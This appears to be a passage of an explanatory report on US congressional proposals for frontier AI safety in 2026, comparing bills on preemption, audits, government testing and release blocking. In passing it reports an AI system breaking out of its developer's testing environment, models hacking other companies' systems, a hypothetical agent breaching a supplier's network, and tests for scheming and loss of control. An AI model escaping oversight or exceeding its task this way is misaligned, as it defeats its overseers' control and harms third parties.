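| Defense bill, late 2025 | Never settled | None agreed | Left out |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Revised |
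| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Fewer than the June draft | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Introduced, then revised |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks | Talks stalled |
| Three main proposals, late 2026 | No stronger laws | Vary | Before Congress |

The 2025 attempts show that preemption without strong federal requirements loses nearly all Democrats and enough Republicans to fail. The Republicans objected for different reasons. Governors did not want to lose power to Washington, Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and Hawley distrusted large technology companies. Exceptions could satisfy some of them, but each one made the moratorium less useful to the companies that wanted it.

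There is less evidence about bills with strong duties and no preemption, because neither chamber has voted on one for frontier AI. The White House asked for preemption in the order and the March framework. The main business groups want it too, and the Leading the Future super PAC network began a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy in late 2025, Lau and colleagues reported. A president who wants preemption can veto a bill without it, and 41 senators can keep such a bill from reaching a vote.

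A bill that combines the two could in principle satisfy both sides, as the 2022 privacy bill nearly did. But the terms are hard to set, and safety groups thought the June draft overrode too much state law for what it offered. In the Senate talks, however, the main public dispute was over safety testing. Stan reported that the negotiators were fighting over who would run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

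## What do the frontier AI bills of 2026 propose, and what has changed in Congress?

The frontier AI bills became stricter during 2026. The draft that two House members released in June relied on published safety plans and private auditors. The three main proposals as of December would all let the government block a dangerous model. None has come to a vote in the full House or Senate, and only one has a Republican sponsor. Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

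### The June draft

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, those companies would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.

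These duties closely followed the state laws, but the penalties were much larger. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that the draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. A company that ignored one requirement for 30 days could have owed $30 million.

The draft left most of the checking to "independent verification organizations", private firms that the Commerce Department would license. Each large developer would have to hire one to check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan and whether the plan reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The second check matters because a company can follow a plan that is too weak.

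The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that private auditing firms adapt faster than a federal regulator. But these firms would depend on the developers for their fees, and the draft protected them from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited. Few firms might have wanted the work without that protection, but it left the loss of their license as the main penalty for a careless audit.

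The draft would also have given permanent legal status to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements. CAISI's budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, and it could have paid technical experts above the normal federal pay scale.

No official had to approve a model before its release. A developer had to publish a report on a new model's risks, but could do so on the day of the release. The US attorney general or a state attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation.

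Much of the 269-page draft covered other subjects, including AI education, fraud and research grants. One section would have required employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses.

The draft had three sponsors from each party, but other members quickly rejected it. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. One of them, Ted Lieu, had led an earlier House task force on AI with Obernolte.

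### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced the part on frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Democrats were Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, and the Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin. By comparison, Wyden and Clarke took almost three years to rewrite the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

The new bill changed which companies would be covered. According to PolicyRisk, it defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. The developer also had to work on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The new bill would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the June draft would have left out.

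*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would require large developers to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary of the results. Developers the bill calls "very large" would also need a licensed organization to assess, on a continuing basis, whether their safety plan, governance and risk monitoring are adequate.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would run the system. This official would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety plans and the licensing of auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have given the FTC two years.

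That deadline may be unrealistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill sets up the office in a single line of its definitions, yet makes it responsible for writing the rules and receiving every company's plans and reports. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had a slower schedule, but it specified how many people the FTC could hire.

Supporters called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far. In *What They’re Saying*, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's collection of endorsements, the Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill's emergency powers and independent oversight. Some groups in the collection still asked for changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

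Trahan revised the bill in November. Her new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it lets the government block dangerous models. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues called its approach the least prescriptive of the three main proposals.

Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by December 4, though Trahan said they were still talking. The July version would have given companies a single national standard, and Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support one. Trahan may have lost her Republican partners by dropping that standard. But Obernolte could still join, and a Republican backed the next proposal even though it didn't include preemption.

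### The SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

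Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

Government testing removes the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors. But its effectiveness depends on whether the government can hire people who understand the newest models, and on whether the administration wants strict tests. The FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission both changed course after the 2024 election, and CAISI's evaluators could do the same.

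The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to test the security of the company's network, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's network. The supplier could hold the developer liable, even though nobody told the agent to break in there.

Another provision covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. CAISI could require a company to state and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would require an agreed way to measure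 them.

The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened on July 1, 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

### The MONITOR Act and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week as the SAFE draft. It would license advanced AI models, requiring developers to get approval before release. Independent verification organizations would test the models, as in Trahan's bill, but the government would decide whether they could go on sale. The bill has no Republican sponsor.

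Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed mandatory testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and assigns the testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that maintain nuclear weapons. The department would have to begin within 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests, some of them classified, would check for loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

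A developer that refused to take part could not release its model. The bill sets no passing score, so the tests would mostly inform a later decision by Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

### A dangerous model under each bill

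Suppose a company large enough to fall under every bill's strictest rules finishes training a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Under the June draft, it could publish its risk report and release the model the same day. A private auditor would later judge whether its safety plan was good enough. Under Trahan's November revision, a private organization would still assess the company, but the Commerce Department could block the model if it was dangerous. Under Schiff's bill, the company would have to wait for approval.

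Under the SAFE draft, the government would intervene earliest, because its evaluators would test the model before the company's engineers began using it. A license for public release does not address damage that a model causes while the company is using it internally.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who does the testing or auditing | Can officials stop a release? | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
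| Great American AI Act draft, June | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Licensed private firms | Only through a court | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Private auditors and licensed firms | In an emergency | Introduced, then revised |
| FRONTIER Act, November | No Republicans | Private firms | Yes | Revised text published |
| SAFE AI Act | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Government evaluators | Yes | Discussion draft |
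| MONITOR Act | No Republicans | Private firms | Yes, a license is required | Introduced |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Energy Department | If the developer refuses testing | Introduced |

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other advocacy groups had asked for, at minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE draft meets all three demands. Trahan's revision leaves out the binding standards but meets the other two. Consumer Reports, one of the signers, also endorsed the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022.

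### Two drafts that nobody introduced

The Senate talks between Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar could have produced a bill with more powerful supporters than any of these. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles Colorado's abandoned duty of reasonable care, but it would cover catastrophic risks instead of discrimination.

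On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By September 29, Cruz was telling Everett and Gold that he was frustrated the two parties still had no agreement.

Anthropic also wrote a bill and circulated it to lawmakers. After Politico published a leaked copy in October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This complicates the picture of Anthropic as the pro-regulation side of the election spending, since a company can want federal rules in general and still want weaker ones than Congress is considering.

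### How far did the bills get?

The AI bills that passed the House in 2026 dealt with small businesses and children, not frontier AI. House committees cannot have approved the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act over the summer, because their sponsors had not yet published them. H.R. 9925 was introduced in late July, just before the August recess.

In October, Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to force through an AI bill of their choosing. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) named two candidates, the Thune and Klobuchar bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bills in the table had little time left by early December, since any that do not become law by January 3 will expire.

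When Beyer released the SAFE outline, he said the sponsors were working "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction" and still wanted advice on the text. That suggests they were preparing more for the next Congress than for the last few weeks of this one.

### Do any of the bills cover discrimination?

These bills would do almost nothing for rejected job applicants, because they focus on catastrophic risks rather than harms such as a hiring tool ranking women below men. Trahan's office listed the catastrophic risks in the June draft as cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. The FRONTIER Act has a similar focus on weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, according to BillTrack50.

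The June draft addressed civil rights law, but it would have kept existing state and federal discrimination laws in force and given companies no new duty to look for unequal results.

Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three main proposals mentions a duty to test for discrimination. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes closest, because the Energy Department's tests would cover serious erosions of civil liberties. But those tests would apply to the largest general-purpose models, and a résumé-ranking tool may run on a much smaller one.

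Like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the frontier bills would require companies to write down what could go wrong and report to an agency. The newer bills add outside testing, and the December versions also add the power to stop a product, which Wyden and Clarke never proposed. The frontier bills would also apply to far fewer companies.

### What pushed members to act?

The April announcement of Mythos brought Trahan to the negotiations. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

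The September letter from advocacy groups cited several whistleblower accounts and incidents over the summer involving groups of AI agents. In November, Jacobs said companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems".

Unlike most victims of algorithmic discrimination, the victims of these incidents usually know they have been harmed and can tell Congress about it. But the harm so far has been small compared with the catastrophes the bills are meant to prevent, and members would be legislating mainly against something that has not happened.

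The incidents also changed the position of at least one important Republican. Brett Guthrie, whose House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the 2025 moratorium, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". Members of both parties have now endorsed the power to stop a dangerous model, although an emergency switch is much easier to support than standards, audits and licenses.

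### AI as an election issue

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In the same poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

The 91% figure is weak evidence of which bill people want, because a respondent who favors guardrails could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban. Almost everyone can agree with a proposal when the question mentions no drawbacks, and agreeing doesn't mean that a person would vote for a candidate because of it. Transformer's own poll, which used a more specific question, found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown in AI.

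The midterm result is weak evidence that voters chose Democrats to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had been "a major campaign issue all over the country," but he has called for a pause on advanced AI and so has a motive to see it that way. The super PACs also treated AI as a major issue, but their heaviest spending was in a single primary. Democrats also had many other advantages in a midterm under a Republican president.

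Members' beliefs about the election may matter more than the actual causes of the result. In early December, two members wrote for Transformer's series on the 2028 presidential race. Trahan argued that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters want. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

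### Sixty votes and a signature

Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election. They would have had to gain 13 seats to reach 60, which neither party had done in one election since 1958, so they will need Republican votes. A party with 51 seats needs nine senators from the other side.

The House majority can pass a bill without Republican help, but only if its leaders want it, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act's sponsors found in 2022.

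President Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators if all of them vote. Fifty-one Democrats would need 16 Republicans to join them against a president of their own party.

The president's position has changed several times. In March, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Zweifel-Keegan noted in June that the Obernolte and Trahan draft would have clashed badly with White House policy if Trump had not recently changed course on frontier models. Yet Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) still described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

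Reuters reported in early November that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements suggest that Trump could accept a modest bill and might oppose a strong one, but they do not rule out his signing either. The administration has already held back models without a statute, so he might accept a bill that writes this power into law. He seems less likely to accept one that gives private auditors, courts or the states more control.

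### The new chairs and the select committee

Maria Cantwell will probably chair Senate Commerce and Frank Pallone will probably chair House Energy and Commerce, because the parties usually follow seniority. Both chaired those committees in 2022, and neither committee ever voted on the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Cantwell raised concerns about the bipartisan Senate talks in September, and as chair she could refuse to take up a deal she disliked.

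Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee and would normally become its chair. The chair has considerable power over taxes, trade and health care, but does not control bills that go to the Commerce Committee. Clarke would be in the majority on Energy and Commerce again if she keeps her place. So the bill's two chief sponsors will have more influence in Congress, but neither is in line to decide whether the bill gets a markup.

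The sponsors of the frontier bills hold different committee seats. Trahan and Obernolte both sit on Energy and Commerce. None of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors does, and Schiff is not on Senate Commerce. Clarke's bill stalled even though she sat on the right committee, but Trahan's seat lets her offer her text as an amendment to another member's bill.

Senate Democrats will also choose the majority leader, who sets the floor schedule. Control of the schedule can stop a bill even after a committee has approved it almost unanimously, as happened when Speaker Pelosi refused to hold a vote on the 2022 privacy bill. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in this Congress, organized the closed forums of 2023.

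Some senators want to bypass the existing committees. On November 20, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set AI guardrails quickly, and that one senator had proposed a select committee. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a bipartisan committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946.

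The atomic energy committee is an unusual model because it could write bills and send them to both chambers, while most select and joint committees can only investigate. A committee with those powers would put AI safety in front of members who know the subject, instead of leaving it to compete with shipping, aviation and broadband in the Commerce Committee. It could also settle differences between the House and Senate early, which Congress never managed with the privacy bills.

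But existing chairs would lose control of a major subject, so they have reason to resist. Setting up the committee would also take time. If it could only hold hearings and write reports, it might repeat the forums of 2023. Critics also came to see the atomic energy committee as too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

In the House, Beyer and Moran are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. A caucus is an informal group that cannot mark up a bill, but it could help recruit Republican sponsors, which Wyden and Clarke failed to do in four attempts.

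### Forecasts of passage

In June, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* said many observers thought the Obernolte and Trahan draft was unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House. In late July, Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who had criticized that draft, called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but passing a bill of this kind still seemed to him like "a pretty heavy lift".

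Those forecasts came before the election and before the bills dropped preemption. Predictions in December were mixed. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert who used to work for Walmart, told Newsweek that AI leaders should expect "some congressional action on safety" and strengthen their internal controls now. She thought both parties might support requiring testing and reports on safety plans and incidents, but she was unsure whether the government has any legal means to order an industry-wide pause.

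Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, expected much less. He argued that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and pay for politicians' campaigns, and said, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." The leaked Anthropic draft gives some support to his claim that executives write the rules, but the members who published bills in November and December proposed considerably more than Anthropic had asked for.

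None of these forecasters gave odds, and not all of them predicted the same thing. Congress could prove O'Connor right by passing a law that requires incident reports and safety plans, even if the licenses and government evaluators that Schiff, Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy want never reach the floor.
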